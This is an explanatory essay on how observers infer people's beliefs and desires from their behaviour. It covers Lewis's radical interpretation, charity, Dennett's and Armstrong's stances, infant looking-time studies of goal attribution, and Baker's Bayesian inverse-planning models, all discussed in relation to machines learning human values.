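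Lewis then argued that even a reading that passes this test can be absurd. He grouped together possible worlds that are exactly alike in everything Karl ever senses or does, and that differ only in things that never reach him. Each world has a probability, which says how likely Karl thinks it is, and a value, which says how much he would like it. Karl's choices depend on the total probability of each group and on its average value, but not on which world in the group has which numbers. An interpreter can therefore swap the numbers around inside a group without changing any prediction. Here is a case with invented figures, for worlds in which Karl buys a coffee:

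| What happens to people Karl never hears of | Sensible reading | Swapped reading |
|---|---|---|
| They live well | probability 0.9, value 10 | probability 0.1, value 0 |
| They suffer terribly | probability 0.1, value 0 | probability 0.9, value 10 |
| Expected value of buying the coffee | 9 | 9 |

On the swapped reading, Karl is nearly sure that the strangers are in agony, and delighted about it. He never does anything to show it, and nothing he sees will change his mind, because the two worlds look the same to him. He is perfectly rational on both readings. Lewis called his simplifications "dire", since they left out changes in a person's basic values and the limits of human logic, but he conjectured that the same swap would work in a fuller model.

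### The saucer of mud

An interpreter therefore has to reject some beliefs and desires for being unreasonable in themselves. The usual example, from the philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe, is a saucer of mud. Suppose Karl scoops some mud from a riverbank into a saucer and carries it home. If he is a potter, or thinks mud will cure his rash, nobody will be puzzled. But suppose he says he wants it for no purpose and doesn't enjoy its look, smell or feel. Anscombe thought that to want something is to see some good in it, and in this case Karl sees none. Lewis wrote in *Reduction of Mind* (1994), in a passage Elliott quotes, that "a bedrock craving for a saucer of mud would be unintelligible".

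The word "bedrock" matters because people want many odd things as a means to something else. Some people do crave earth, but someone who says she likes the taste has made her craving easier to understand.

With suitable beliefs, a craving for mud could explain anyone's life, not just the life of someone who carries mud around. Suppose Karl works in a bank, pays his mortgage and visits his mother on Sundays. Perhaps all he has ever wanted is a saucer of mud, and he believes he will receive one after forty years of blameless conduct, provided he never picks one up himself. Each of his actions is then the best way to get it. We reject this reading because nobody has a basic desire like that, and because nothing in Karl's life could have given him such a belief.

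Lewis also excluded desires that contain an arbitrary condition. His example is a basic desire to live a long life unless one was born on a Monday, in which case the desire is to live for an even number of weeks. A man born on a Tuesday might behave exactly the same with this desire as with an ordinary desire for a long life. Lewis held that an interpreter should attribute the ordinary desire by default, and the strange one only if there is some positive reason to, such as the man's having said or thought something about Mondays.

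This resembles a prior, and Lewis called such presumptions "*a priori*", though evidence can override them. But he thought they were part of what it is to have a desire with a particular content, rather than a psychological discovery about what people tend to want. Without them, he thought, the question of what Karl wants would have no answer.

It is harder to say how far these presumptions narrow down the possible readings. Lewis accepted that no reading may fit all the principles perfectly, and that different compromises can then be equally good. He mentioned "the confused desires of a compulsive thief", and the woman whose bid for wine follows the last number she wrote down may be another case. But he did not accept that two different readings could both fit perfectly. Proving that they could, he wrote, would only prove that some constraint was still missing. That makes his view very hard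 to refute. Someone building a machine that learns what people want would still need to know what the missing constraints are, because confidence that they exist is not enough to build it.

### Charity and humanity

Lewis's principle of charity came partly from Donald Davidson, who wanted an interpreter to find a speaker "consistent, a believer of truths, and a lover of the good". The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Donald Davidson* divides this into two principles, coherence among the speaker's attitudes and correspondence between the speaker's beliefs and the world. In 1973, Richard Grandy proposed the *principle of humanity*, under which the interpreter instead assumes that the speaker's beliefs, desires and actions are connected in the same way as the interpreter's own. The speaker can then be wrong wherever the interpreter would have been wrong too.

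Suppose the coffee stall closed for good last night, nobody has told the woman from the tea stall, and she sets off for it this morning as usual. The interpreter knows that it has closed. An interpreter who follows a crude version of charity gives her true beliefs wherever possible, and so concludes that she knows this too and is going for the walk or to look at the shutters. An interpreter who follows the principle of humanity concludes that she wants a coffee and thinks the stall is open, as anybody who had bought coffee there yesterday would. Almost everyone would choose the second reading before she reached the stall.

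Davidson could fairly object that his charity applies to all her beliefs together, and that one false belief about a stall makes little difference. He was also working on a different problem. As Lewis describes it, Davidson's interpreter starts with the sentences a speaker believes and has to work out both what they mean and what the speaker thinks. If the speaker might be wrong about anything, the sentences could mean anything. Lewis preferred to settle Karl's beliefs and desires first and then work out the meanings, treating speech as another kind of behaviour in the first step.

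McGinn (1986), in *Radical interpretation and epistemology*, attacked charity more directly. He argued that if interpretation had to make people mostly right, sceptical doubts about the external world and other minds could not even arise. He thought it absurd to dispose of them so easily.

Lewis had already suggested a better version of charity. Karl and the interpreter may hold different beliefs, but a single method of learning from evidence should lead each of them to roughly the beliefs they hold, given the life each has lived. Similarly, a single set of basic values should produce both people's desires, given their different beliefs. The match is only approximate because upbringing also makes a difference. For example, Karl may or may not have learned "to like raw eel". By 1983, Lewis was using "sophisticated" charity and humanity as two names for the same kind of principle.

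Charity does not exclude the anti-rational planner if it covers only what people believe and want. Suppose Karl burns his savings. A charitable interpreter could credit him with a sensible desire to keep the money and a true belief that banknotes burn, then blame the burning on a planner that always does the worst thing. This kind of charity even favours the anti-rational planner whenever somebody does something foolish. Davidson's demand for coherence would prevent this if it covers the link between desire and action as well as the links among beliefs. Lewis covered the link to action with a separate principle, Rationalization.

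Grandy's principle of humanity excludes the anti-rational planner. The interpreter's own desires generally lead her to try to get what she wants, so she must assume that Karl's do the same. This result depends on what the interpreter is like, since an anti-rational interpreter who followed the principle would take everyone else to be anti-rational too. The principle replaces the assumption that people are rational with the assumption that they resemble the interpreter, which brings it close to simulation theory. In *Charity, Self Interpretation, and Belief*, Jackman (2003) defends N. L. Wilson's version of the principle of charity and argues that it, too, is compatible with simulation accounts of interpretation. He says Wilson's version differs significantly from those of Quine and Davidson.

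Both the principle of humanity and the better version of charity depend on what it was reasonable for Karl to think given his evidence, and critics have replied that his evidence is itself partly mental. People sometimes see what they expect to see, so the interpreter can't list Karl's experiences first and work out his beliefs afterwards. Elliott replies that Lewis never meant the interpreter to proceed in that order. A state counts as the experience of seeing something round partly because round things usually cause it, and partly because it leads to the beliefs and actions expected of someone who has seen a round thing. The interpreter therefore has to work out Karl's experiences, beliefs and desires together, from the physical stimulation he receives and the way his body moves.

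### Desires as inner states

*Interpretationism* is the view that a person's beliefs and desires are whatever the correct interpretation attributes to them. Robert Williams defended a view of this kind in 2020, and many readers have found one in Lewis's *Radical Interpretation*. Elliott thinks they are mistaken, and Lewis later described himself as "a robust realist about beliefs and desires". For Lewis, beliefs and desires are states inside a person that cause behaviour, and interpretation only identifies which state is which.

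Lewis (1983), in *Postscripts to "Radical Interpretation"*, explained this with a pocket calculator, the Texas Instruments 58C. A certain hardware state counts as storing the number 6099241494 in register 17 because of what that state does in 58Cs generally. If a fault in one calculator stops the state from doing its usual job, Lewis says the calculator still has the number in its register, because it is in the state that stores that number in other 58Cs. Similarly, Karl might want to be famous even though nothing he does suggests it, because he is in the state that makes other people seek fame.

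On Lewis's view, the two business owners can really differ, which answers the commenter who doubted it. The owner who wants a loss might be in the state that leads most people to ruin a firm, and a fault might make that state do the opposite in him. Nobody could discover this from his accounts, but somebody who compared his brain with other people's might. Lewis identifies a state by what it typically does, so he rules out most people being like this owner.

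### Facts or stances

Daniel Dennett described how an observer can predict what something will do by taking the *intentional stance* towards it. The observer treats it as a rational agent, works out what it ought to believe, given its situation and purpose, and what it ought to want, and predicts that it will act accordingly. People do this with a program that plays Go, whereas they predict a planet's path from physical laws. Dennett justifies the stance by arguing that it picks out real patterns. Somebody who calculated every electrical signal in the computer running the Go program could predict its next move, but would miss that the program will find a good reply to almost anything its opponent does.

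Armstrong's *Preferences as an (instinctive) stance* (2019) goes further and claims that an agent's having certain preferences "is not a fact about the world" but an interpretation. It feels like a fact because people instinctively interpret each other and themselves in the same way. An evolved capacity for empathy makes this easy, and people have applied it to the weather too. They found "Thor is angry" a natural explanation of lightning, although it is far more complicated than electromagnetism. Armstrong argues that an AI system could predict human behaviour perfectly and still conclude that humans are fully rational, and that it "would not be wrong".

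Armstrong accepts that Dennett's stance is good for predicting people, but he wants to know what they prefer so that somebody can give it to them. A defender of Dennett could say that the two coffee buyers follow a single pattern, described in two ways. That seems right for prediction, but a helper still wouldn't know which description to act on.

The commenter Veedrac, whose objection had prompted Armstrong's essay, replied that liking something is an objective state. Veedrac prefers a happy and meaningful life to one of pure agony, and anybody who denies this "is factually wrong about the state of the world". The theorem shows that many mathematical functions can represent a person's preferences, just as many scales can represent temperature. If a thermometer were numbered backwards, so that hotter things got lower numbers, some things would still be hotter than others. Veedrac also pointed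 out that the proof is about functions, and that nobody has shown that a physical brain competently pursuing a good outcome is no simpler than one pursuing a bad outcome as incompetently as possible.

Armstrong answered that a generic outside observer would not find any specific set of preferences in us. This didn't trouble him much, because he thought it was enough for people to have preferences by the standards they share. Veedrac then asked whether even a superintelligent observer who fully understood conscious experience would find no sense in which people like some things more than others. I think Armstrong's argument is weak against this case, since his proof concerns behaviour and establishes little about what such an observer could learn from experience itself.

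Armstrong could still say that the observer would need a way to tell which experiences count as liking, and Lewis's way of doing this already assumes that people mostly pursue what they like.

Another critic argued that computers plainly have files, even though the same proof would show that they don't. Physicists could in principle simulate every particle in a computer without mentioning files, and countless schemes would give different interpretations of the same disk's contents. Yet talking about files helps people predict what the machine will do. The critic roughly defined files as what you see when you click on the file viewer. We could define a person's values in a similarly rough way, as whatever their actions promote better than most other possible actions would. Both definitions still need to specify what counts as a click or a possible action, but neither seems hopeless.

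The analogy shows that a choice of concepts doesn't make the answer arbitrary. A visitor who had never heard of files would have no reason to look for them, but would still be wrong to say that a full disk was empty. But the file viewer is part of the computer, and its designers decided how it should read the disk. Nobody has supplied an agreed viewer for human values. The nearest thing is what people say when they reflect on their lives, and under the theorem, that is more behaviour. The critic's definition also includes the assumption that people's actions mostly promote their values, which the anti-rational reading contradicts.

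Armstrong has described many of these disputes as a difference of emphasis. He says that a conclusion about preferences depends on an assumption, while his critics say that the assumption is obviously true and so the conclusion is too. Both sides would often make the same inference about the same person, and they differ more over what it means for that inference to be wrong. If liking is an inner state, an observer can be mistaken about it even when everybody agrees, and a machine that understood minds well enough might correct human judgements. If preferences are a stance, the machine must be given the human stance before it can find them, and an observer is accurate only in the sense of agreeing with the person concerned or with other people.

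## Infants watching a ball jump a barrier: is the assumption inborn?

If people are born with the stance that Armstrong describes, infants should show signs of it before they have had much chance to learn it. Infants can't say what they think someone is trying to do, so psychologists measure how long they look. An infant who sees the same event many times loses interest and looks away sooner, which psychologists call *habituation*. The experimenter then shows her new events. If she looks longer at one than at another, psychologists usually take this to mean that she did not expect that event.

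Gergely, Nádasdy and colleagues (1995) used this method in *Taking the intentional stance at 12 months of age* to test whether one-year-olds expect an agent to pursue its goal sensibly.

### A jump with nothing to jump over

In their computer animation, a small circle and a large circle stand on either side of a rectangle. The small circle jumps over the rectangle and touches the large one. Once infants have habituated to this, they see two versions without the rectangle. In one, the small circle makes the same jump over empty space. In the other, it goes straight to the large circle.

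An infant who had learned only what the movement looked like should look longer at the straight path, because it is new to her. An infant who thought the small circle was trying to reach the large one should look longer at the jump, because it is no longer needed. The 12-month-olds looked longer at the jump.

The infants might simply enjoy watching things jump, so the experimenters also tested a control group. These infants saw the same jump and the same two test events, but during habituation the rectangle stood behind the small circle, so it did not block the circle's path. They looked about equally at the two test events. Baillargeon, Scott and Bian (2016) interpret this kind of result to mean that the infants could find no rational explanation for the earlier movement, so they had no basis for predicting the next one.

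In *Teleological and referential understanding of action in infancy*, Csibra (2003), a member of the original team, reports the same pattern in nine-month-olds. The team also tested six-month-olds, but Csibra claims the effect only for the two older groups. Liu (2021), summarising a doctoral thesis, describes later experiments in which six-month-olds did expect agents to limit the effort they put into their actions.

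### Action, goal and constraints

Csibra and Gergely (1998), in *The teleological origins of mentalistic action explanations*, explain these results by what they call the *teleological stance*. An infant who takes this stance accepts a goal as the explanation for an action only if the action seems the most justifiable way to reach that goal under the physical constraints. The goal of touching the large circle therefore explains a jump when a rectangle is in the way, but not when the path is clear.

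The teleological stance doesn't involve beliefs or desires, unlike Dennett's intentional stance, which its name echoes. Csibra and Gergely illustrate the difference with two answers to why the chicken crossed the road. "To get to the other side" refers only to a future state of the world, whereas "It wanted to be on the other side" attributes a desire to the chicken. They think infants start with the first kind of explanation and later extend it to the second. The extension helps them explain what people do when they are mistaken. The woman who sets off for a coffee stall that closed last night is not taking an efficient route to coffee, but her walk makes sense to a child who can understand that she believes the stall is open.

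An infant who knows two of the three elements should be able to work out the third. Csibra describes an animation in which a big ball follows a small one. The small ball goes through a narrow gap between two barriers, the big ball goes around them, and both leave the screen before the big ball catches the small one. Twelve-month-olds still seemed to understand the chase. When the experimenters widened the gap, infants looked longer if the big ball took its old detour than if it went through. Another group saw the small ball stop, and these infants looked longer if the big ball rolled past the small one than if it stopped beside it.

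Another experiment tested whether infants could infer a constraint. A ball jumped on its way to another ball, but a screen hid the area under the jump. When the screen came down, 12-month-olds looked longer if the area was empty than if it contained an obstacle. Physics doesn't require an obstacle there, so the infants must have expected one because of how the ball moved.

The agents in these experiments look nothing like people. Twelve-month-olds are more likely to attribute a goal to something that appears to move by itself than to something another object has launched. But nine- and 12-month-olds still attributed goals when Csibra and colleagues removed every sign of self-propulsion and life, as long as the movement was efficient. Attributing goals to such objects is easier to explain by an inborn assumption about agents in general than by a habit of comparing others with oneself, although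 an infant could conceivably put herself in the ball's place too.

### Agents that do things badly

In *Motor competence as integral to attribution of goal* (Premack and Premack, 1997), David Premack and Ann James Premack accepted that the infants had attributed a goal to the small circle but denied that the infants had judged it rational, as the original team had claimed. In their view, taking the shortest path shows motor competence, and rationality is a much more demanding idea that belongs to adults. They also pointed out that if infants attribute goals only to rational agents, as the original account implies, there can be no such thing as an irrational agent with a goal.

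Premack and Premack described several actions in which adults would see a goal, and said that no existing theory could predict which ones an infant would accept as goal-directed. A ball might jump much higher than the barrier requires, or turn a couple of playful flips on the way over. A little man might walk backwards to his destination, or clean his glasses as he walks without looking where he is going.

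Part of this dispute is about the word "rational", since both sides expect an infant to be surprised when an agent fails to adapt its path. But the point about irrational agents matters a great deal for goal inference, because an infant with a strict teleological stance would never consider the anti-rational planner. For her, a goal is by definition something that an action serves efficiently. This resembles Lewis's view that the meaning of "want" excludes a species of coffee-haters who always buy coffee. She also couldn't understand Shah's smoker, who wants a long life and pursues it badly. When an action is wasteful, she can stop attributing the goal or look for another one, but she can't conclude that the agent has made a mistake.

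By 18 months, children seem able to infer a goal they haven't seen achieved. In a 1995 study by Andrew Meltzoff that Csibra describes, 18-month-olds watched an adult try and apparently fail to do something with an unfamiliar object. When given the object, they did what the adult had been trying to do instead of copying the failure. Twelve-month-olds failed a similar test. Csibra suggests that the task may be too hard for them, since they have to ignore the outcome they saw and replace it with one they inferred.

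Adults can also explain an inefficient movement by treating the movement itself as the goal. Schachner and Carey (2013) note that current accounts treat inefficiency as evidence against a goal, but that people all over the world regularly watch dances and rituals. A dancer who crosses the floor in circles takes an inefficient route to the other side, yet nobody thinks she is failing. This explanation has the same form as the degenerate pair that rewards H for pressing exactly the buttons it presses. Although it is sensible for a dance, it would be absurd to explain a person's whole life this way, and an observer can't work out from the movements alone where to stop using it.

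### Which goal the agent values more

In Amanda Woodward's 1998 study, six- and nine-month-olds watched a real person reach repeatedly for, say, a bear on the left rather than a ball on the right. The experimenter then swapped the toys. The infants looked longer when the person reached left for the ball than when she reached right for the bear. They had apparently connected the reach with the bear rather than with the left-hand side. Csibra objects that infants could do this just by telling apart two outcomes, without thinking that the hand moved *in order to* get the bear.

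The display is also ambiguous about whether the person likes the bear or is avoiding the ball. Feiman, Carey and Cushman (2015) point out that researchers have usually assumed infants will see her as approaching the bear. If a third toy were added, an observer who assumes she is competent could tell which is true, because someone who likes the bear should also choose it over the new toy, whereas someone avoiding the ball may have no preference. This is an ordinary ambiguity that more evidence can remove, as in the example of the shade by the coffee stall.

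Liu, Ullman and colleagues asked whether infants can tell how much an agent values a goal (*Ten-month-old infants infer the value of goals from the costs of actions*, 2017). They assumed that an agent maximises U = R − C, the reward it gets from a goal minus the cost of reaching it. A model of how adults infer goals is based on the same assumption. In their first experiment, an animated character jumps a low barrier to reach one friend but refuses a medium one. It jumps a medium barrier to reach the other friend but refuses a high one. If the barriers cost 1, 2 and 3 units of effort (invented figures), the first friend is worth between 1 and 2 units to the character and the second between 2 and 3.

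The character accepts once and declines once for each friend, so infants can't work out its preference by counting visits. The jumps also take the same time. In the test, both friends stand on level ground at the same distance from the character, which goes to one of them. Infants looked longer when it chose the friend for whom it had made less effort. The next two experiments replaced the barriers with ramps and then with gaps, to check that infants were not responding just to height or distance.

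| What made the journey costly | Infants | Mean looking, less valued friend | Mean looking, more valued friend | Effect in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Height of a barrier | 24 | 28.4 s | 21.8 s | 0.50 |
| Steepness of a ramp | 24 | 30.9 s | 27.1 s | 0.41 |
| Width of a gap | 32 | 23.1 s | 17.5 s | 0.40 |

Each experiment is small and its result only moderately strong, and the second and third used one-tailed tests, which count a difference only in the predicted direction. Together, the three experiments tested 80 infants and provide much better evidence. On average, the infants looked for 27.0 seconds at the less valued choice and 21.6 at the other, an effect of 0.42 standard deviations. A simple rule about paths can't easily explain all three results, because the test involves no obstacle. The infants had to carry something over from the earlier scenes, and the most natural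 explanation seems to be a rough ranking of the two friends.

Even so, these results can't show that infants think the character *wants* to reach its friend. An anti-rational character that disliked both friends and enjoyed effort would make exactly the same choices if those preferences had the right strengths, so an infant who held this bizarre theory would look at each event for just as long.

Liu and colleagues cite earlier research in which infants expected an agent to react with different emotions depending on whether it completed its goal or failed. This is slightly better evidence that infants infer goals, because an infant who expects pleasure after success is doing more than predicting a path, though she also has to assume that an agent shows what it feels.

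### Infants who cannot yet reach

Liu and colleagues say that their studies of ten-month-olds don't show where the expectation of efficiency comes from. Infants that age can't jump a barrier, but they have spent months moving their own bodies and watching other people.

The three explanations make somewhat different predictions. If the expectation is inborn, infants should have it very early and apply it to actions they have never seen or performed. If infants use themselves as a model, as simulation theory holds, they should first understand the actions they can do themselves, and practice should help. If they learn by watching, they should do best with familiar actions. In *The early origins of goal attribution in infancy* (2003), Király, Jovanovic and colleagues set out the disagreement between the teleological stance and Woodward's narrower view that six- and nine-month-olds attribute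 goals only to highly familiar actions such as grasping.

Infants begin to reach for objects and pick them up at about four or five months, so three-month-olds provide a useful test. In the best-known experiments, researchers give them "sticky mittens" covered in Velcro, which let them pick up soft toys by batting at them. After a few minutes of this, they respond to another person's reach as if it were aimed at a particular toy, while untrained infants do not. This looks like good evidence for simulation, and it fits the suggestion that children generalise from their own wants to other people's.

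*Origins of the concepts cause, cost, and goal in prereaching infants* (Liu, Brooks and Spelke, 2019) identifies two problems with that interpretation. First, trained infants attribute a goal to another person only if she wears the same mittens and touches the same toys, whereas infants who had just grasped what a goal is would be expected to generalise more widely. Second, infants trained without barriers expect a person who has been reaching over a barrier to reach directly once it is gone. The training could not have taught them this unless they already knew something about efficient action.

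Liu and colleagues thought ordinary grasping might be hard for three-month-olds to understand. They can't see how much a ball weighs or how firmly a hand is holding it, so it isn't clear to them how the hand makes the ball move. The researchers therefore showed 152 untrained three-month-olds videos of a person reaching over a barrier, then removed the barrier and measured how long the infants looked at a curved reach and at a direct one.

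When a gloved hand picked up a ball, 20 infants looked about equally long at the two reaches, for 18.0 and 16.8 seconds. With a bare hand, another 20 infants looked longer at the inefficient reach, for 9.7 seconds against 8.0. That difference was barely statistically significant, and it did not differ reliably from the result with the glove.

The next experiment was more convincing. The person now touched the ball with her fingertips, and it lit up and made a soft sound. Twenty infants who had seen her reach over a barrier looked at the inefficient reach for 15.4 seconds and the efficient one for 12.4, an effect of half a standard deviation. Another 20 saw the same curved reaches with the barrier out of the way, and they looked slightly longer at the direct reach, for 10.1 seconds compared with 8.8. In further experiments, the preference for the inefficient reach disappeared when the hand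 stopped just short of the ball and the light came on half a second later. Infants this young seem to expect efficiency when they can see that an action has an effect, even though they can't perform the action themselves.

*Infants rationally infer the goals of other people's reaches* (Woo et al., 2023) also reports that untrained three-month-olds can learn whether a particular person is reaching for an object or for a place, but make no such inference from passive movements. The infants don't start out assuming that reaches aim at objects. They could well learn that more specific belief, building on a general expectation that a reach aims at something.

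Southgate, Johnson and Csibra (2008), in *Infants attribute goals even to biomechanically impossible actions*, showed older infants movements that no human body could make. The infants can't have performed such actions or seen anyone else perform them, yet they still attributed goals to them. This counts against any theory on which infants must match what they see to a movement they know how to make in order to recognise a goal.

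Recent reviewers have also become more cautious about the mittens. *Knowing before doing* (Liu and Almeida, 2023) reviews two decades of research on infants who can't yet reach, and describes two findings that seem to conflict. Training leads infants to expect efficient reaches towards particular objects, but under some conditions they show the same expectations without any training. Ni Choisdealbha and Meltzoff (2026) accept that the effect of the mittens may come from the extra conceptual, statistical or causal information that infants get by acting, rather than from the motor experience itself. An infant who lifts a toy with a sticky mitten finds out that hands move things on contact, but she might have learned the same from a clear enough demonstration.

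In an earlier review, Ni Choisdealbha and Meltzoff (2025) also say that many far-reaching claims about mirror neurons have come under deserved scrutiny. These brain cells respond both to doing an action and to seeing it done, and those claims had encouraged the idea that infants understand an action by simulating it in their own motor system.

All this weakens the simplest version of simulation, in which infants understand only what they can do. A broader version remains possible, because an infant might imagine wanting the ball to light up without being able to reach it. Learning could also explain the results. A three-month-old has spent much of her waking life near adults who reach for things, and could have noticed that hands usually go straight to what they touch. She could learn this despite the theorem, because it is a regularity in behaviour and not a fact about what anybody wants.

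Csibra calls newborns' preference for eye contact "most probably innate" based on a study of 17 infants between one and five days old. The infants in the reaching studies were about 108 days old on average. Their expectation of efficiency appears early and does not depend on being able to reach, but this evidence falls short of showing that it is inborn.

### How far to trust a baby's gaze

Critics have long doubted that looking times can support such elaborate conclusions. Skerry and Spelke (2014) report the objection that infants might form expectations about the path of an action without seeing it as directed at a goal. *What do infants understand of others' action?* (2014) argues that "action understanding" covers a mixture of association and prediction mechanisms. An infant who has learned that things go straight unless something is in the way would pass the original test with the small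 circle. The control group would not refute this explanation, since those infants had just watched a circle break that rule repeatedly and might have stopped expecting it to follow any rule.

A rule of this kind explains the obstacle behind the screen less well, and the character choosing between two friends much less well. Defenders can also point to evidence that doesn't rely on looking. In a 2002 study that Csibra describes, 14-month-olds watched a woman switch on a light by touching it with her forehead. Most infants later copied her if her hands had been free, but only a minority did if she had been holding a blanket around herself. Those who saw the blanket presumably thought she had used her head because her hands were occupied.

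Infants also look longer at things simply because they look new. Kunin, Piccolo and colleagues (2024), in *Perceptual and conceptual novelty independently guide infant looking behaviour*, analysed 76 published and unpublished studies and concluded that visual novelty and violated expectations independently affect how long infants look. This is a serious problem for a study if the surprising event also looks newest. In the barrier experiments, however, the surprising event is the familiar curved path, so visual novelty should work against the result.

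The small samples are harder to defend. Most of the groups described here contained between 20 and 32 infants, so a few restless babies could change the result. Liu and colleagues repeated their main finding with three-month-olds in a preregistered experiment, publishing their plans in advance, which makes that finding more credible than the result with the bare hand.

In 2007, Kiley Hamlin and colleagues reported that infants who had watched one character help a climber up a hill and another push the climber down preferred to reach for the helper. The project description for *Infants' Social Evaluation of Helpers and Hinderers* (Lucca, Yuen and colleagues, 2025) calls this the most widely cited demonstration of its kind, and lists successful replications by the original laboratory and at least one other, alongside three failures. Lucca, Yuen and colleagues then repeated the experiment across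 many laboratories through ManyBabies, a network for large studies of infants, and found that the infants' choices did not differ from chance. They concluded that the preference is weaker than earlier estimates, appears later, or does not exist.

This is direct evidence against an early liking for helpers, at least in the hill experiment. It removes some indirect support for the view that infants understand the climber's goal, because infants could hardly prefer a character for helping without knowing what the climber was trying to do. It is also a good reason to be wary of other small studies of infants. But the project measured which character infants reached for, not whether they expected the climber to take an efficient route. An infant may understand that the climber is trying to get to the top and still have no preference between the character who pushes it up and the one who pushes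 it down.

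## Walkers in a maze: goal inference as a calculation

An infant may expect a ball to take the short route to its target. An adult watching a stranger cross a square can also say which of three doors he is probably heading for, how sure she is, and what would change her mind. Since the 2000s, cognitive scientists have modelled this skill as *inverse planning*. The observer works out how a roughly rational agent would act on each possible goal, then reasons backwards to the goal that best explains what the agent did.

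Baker (2012), in *Bayesian Theory of Mind*, compares inferring goals with vision. Computer graphics calculates the picture that a scene would produce, and vision has to recover the scene from the picture. In the same way, planning turns a goal into actions, and an observer has to recover the goal from the actions. In his example, a woman walking down a street suddenly stops, turns and runs the other way. She may be taking an erratic route to the place she always meant to reach, she may have changed her mind, or she may have finished an errand that nobody noticed, such as posting a letter. Baker built a model for each explanation and, with Rebecca Saxe and Joshua Tenenbaum, compared the three models with people's judgements.

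### Aliens heading for A, B or C

Sixteen people at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) watched animations of a small circle moving around a grid 17 squares wide and nine high. The letters A, B and C marked its three possible goals. A and B stayed in the right-hand corners, while C changed position between versions. A wall rose from the bottom edge, sometimes with a gap in it. According to the instructions, the circles were members of an intelligent alien species, each moving towards a different goal, and they could pass through gaps but not walls. Each of the 99 animations paused partway, and participants chose the most likely goal, then rated the others against it on a scale from "equally likely" to "extremely unlikely".

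The models start from the cost of moving. A step up, down or sideways costs one unit, a diagonal step costs about 1.4, and standing still also costs one. The costs stop when the alien reaches its goal, so a perfect planner would always take the cheapest route. Baker's aliens can make mistakes, and the probability that an alien takes action a is

P(a | goal) = exp(β × V(a)) / Σ exp(β × V(a′)), summed over all the actions a′ open to it.

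V(a) is the value of the action, which here is minus the total cost the alien can expect on the way to its goal if it starts with a. The exponential function, exp, turns differences in value into ratios of probability. The parameter β (beta) is how reliably the agent picks the better action. This is the standard formula for noisy rationality. When there are only two actions and one is worth a unit more than the other, it gives these probabilities:

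| β | Probability of the better action |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 |
| 0.5 | 0.62 |
| 2 | 0.88 |
| 5 | 0.99 |

The observer then applies Bayes' rule:

P(goal | actions) ∝ P(actions | goal) × P(goal).

The last term is the observer's prior for that goal. For each goal, the observer multiplies this prior by the probability that an alien with that goal would have moved as this one did, then scales the results to add up to one.

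The effect of the gap in the wall shows that participants considered routes the alien could have taken but didn't, as well as the direction it was heading. Suppose the alien goes around the top of the wall. If the wall is solid, that is the best way to start a trip to either A or B, and participants rated the two about equally. If the wall has a gap, an alien bound for B would have gone through it, and participants watching the same walk rated B much lower.

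### Clumsiness, second thoughts and errands

Baker's first model gives the alien one fixed goal, so it can explain a strange turn only as noise. The second lets the alien change its goal, with a small probability at each step. The third lets the alien make one stop on the way to its goal. He also tested a simple rule that uses only the alien's latest movement and picks whatever it moved towards.

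He compared these models in three tasks. The first was the one with the pauses. In the second, 16 people saw a whole path and then judged what the alien's goal had been at an earlier point. In the third, 23 people watched the same alien reach the same place several times and then predicted its route from a new starting point. The table shows each model's correlation with the average human judgement, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relation.

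| Task | One fixed goal | Goal can change | One stop on the way | Latest movement only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge the goal midway | 0.82 | 0.97 | 0.93 | 0.96 |
| Judge an earlier moment | 0.57 | 0.95 | 0.58 | 0.91 |
| Predict the next route | −0.03 | 0.54 | 0.96 | 0.54 |

The simple rule does almost as well as the best model in the first task, which makes a correlation of 0.97 less impressive. Most of the aliens headed more or less straight for a goal, so an observer could infer it from their direction alone. The rule failed on a small group of animations in which the alien had gone around a wall with a gap and its last few steps fitted A and B equally well. Participants remembered the detour and rated A nearly twice as likely as B, while the rule rated them about equally likely.

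The third task separates the models more clearly. Baker explains it with a man walking home from work. If he wanders slightly off the direct route now and then, he probably just wants to get home. If he detours a few blocks through the same spot every day, he may be buying groceries there. If he passes that spot even when coming from the doctor's, he almost certainly goes there on purpose. Participants judged the aliens the same way. When an alien repeatedly detoured through the same square, they expected it to go there again, and became more confident with each example and with longer detours. When a wall explained the detour, or the paths had no square in common, they expected the direct route.

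Baker points out that a long enough list of errands can fit any path, just as the agent with two buttons can be read as wanting to do each thing it does. His models avoid this degenerate reading by giving complicated goals a lower prior probability, so an extra errand is worth adding only if it explains a good deal of movement. Simplicity could not single out the two-button agent's goal, but it works well here because Baker has already fixed the planner. Once the observer assumes that aliens try to get what they want, the remaining question is how elaborate their wants are, and a preference for simple answers is a sensible way to settle it.

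Even with this restriction, an observer can explain some of the same behaviour by either a change of goal or poor planning. In the first task, the model with one fixed goal matched people's judgements best when β was 0.5, and the model with changing goals matched the same judgements best when β was 2. The fixed-goal model can explain odd turns only as planning errors, whereas the changing-goal model can explain some of them as changes of goal. How irrational an agent seems therefore depends partly on which goals the observer considers.

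The instructions may also have affected how much noise people expected. The instructions for the second task included the sentence "the scientists are not sure how the aliens decide where to go", and the best value of β for the changing-goals model fell from 2 to 0.5. Baker suggests that this sentence led participants to assume noisier aliens, but also notes that the task was harder, which could have made them less sure of everything.

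### A truck that isn't there

The aliens could see the whole maze, but people often can't see what is around the corner and act on a guess. *Rational quantitative attribution of beliefs, desires and percepts in human mentalizing* (Baker, Jara-Ettinger and colleagues, 2017) extended the method to cover such guesses. In its main scenario, a hungry student leaves his office to find lunch. Korean, Lebanese and Mexican food trucks visit the campus, but it has only two parking spaces, and one may be empty. He can see the Korean truck in the near space. A building hides the far space, where the Lebanese truck is parked. He walks past the Korean truck, goes around the building until he can see the far space, turns back, and buys his lunch from the Korean truck.

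Sixteen participants rated how much he wanted each kind of food and what he had expected to find in the far space. Although no Mexican truck appeared in the scene, they judged that he liked Mexican food best, then Korean, then Lebanese, and that he had probably expected to find the Mexican truck there.

Suppose it takes the student one unit of effort to walk around the building and another to walk back. Turning back when he sees the Lebanese truck shows that he prefers Korean food to Lebanese by more than one unit, since the walk back takes one unit. Setting out at all shows that he hoped for something better than Korean food. How much better it had to be depends on how likely he thought he was to find it. If he thought there was a 50% chance that the Mexican truck would be there, the trip makes sense only if he prefers Mexican food to Korean by more than three units. If he was 90% sure,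 a little over 1.2 units would be enough.

This trade-off also made Karl's umbrella hard to interpret, and a single walk does not remove it. But because the observer knows what the student can see from each spot and how much effort each step takes, the observer can rule out many combinations of belief and desire. Baker and colleagues' model starts with a grid of possible beliefs and desires, all roughly equally likely, and updates their probabilities together as the student moves.

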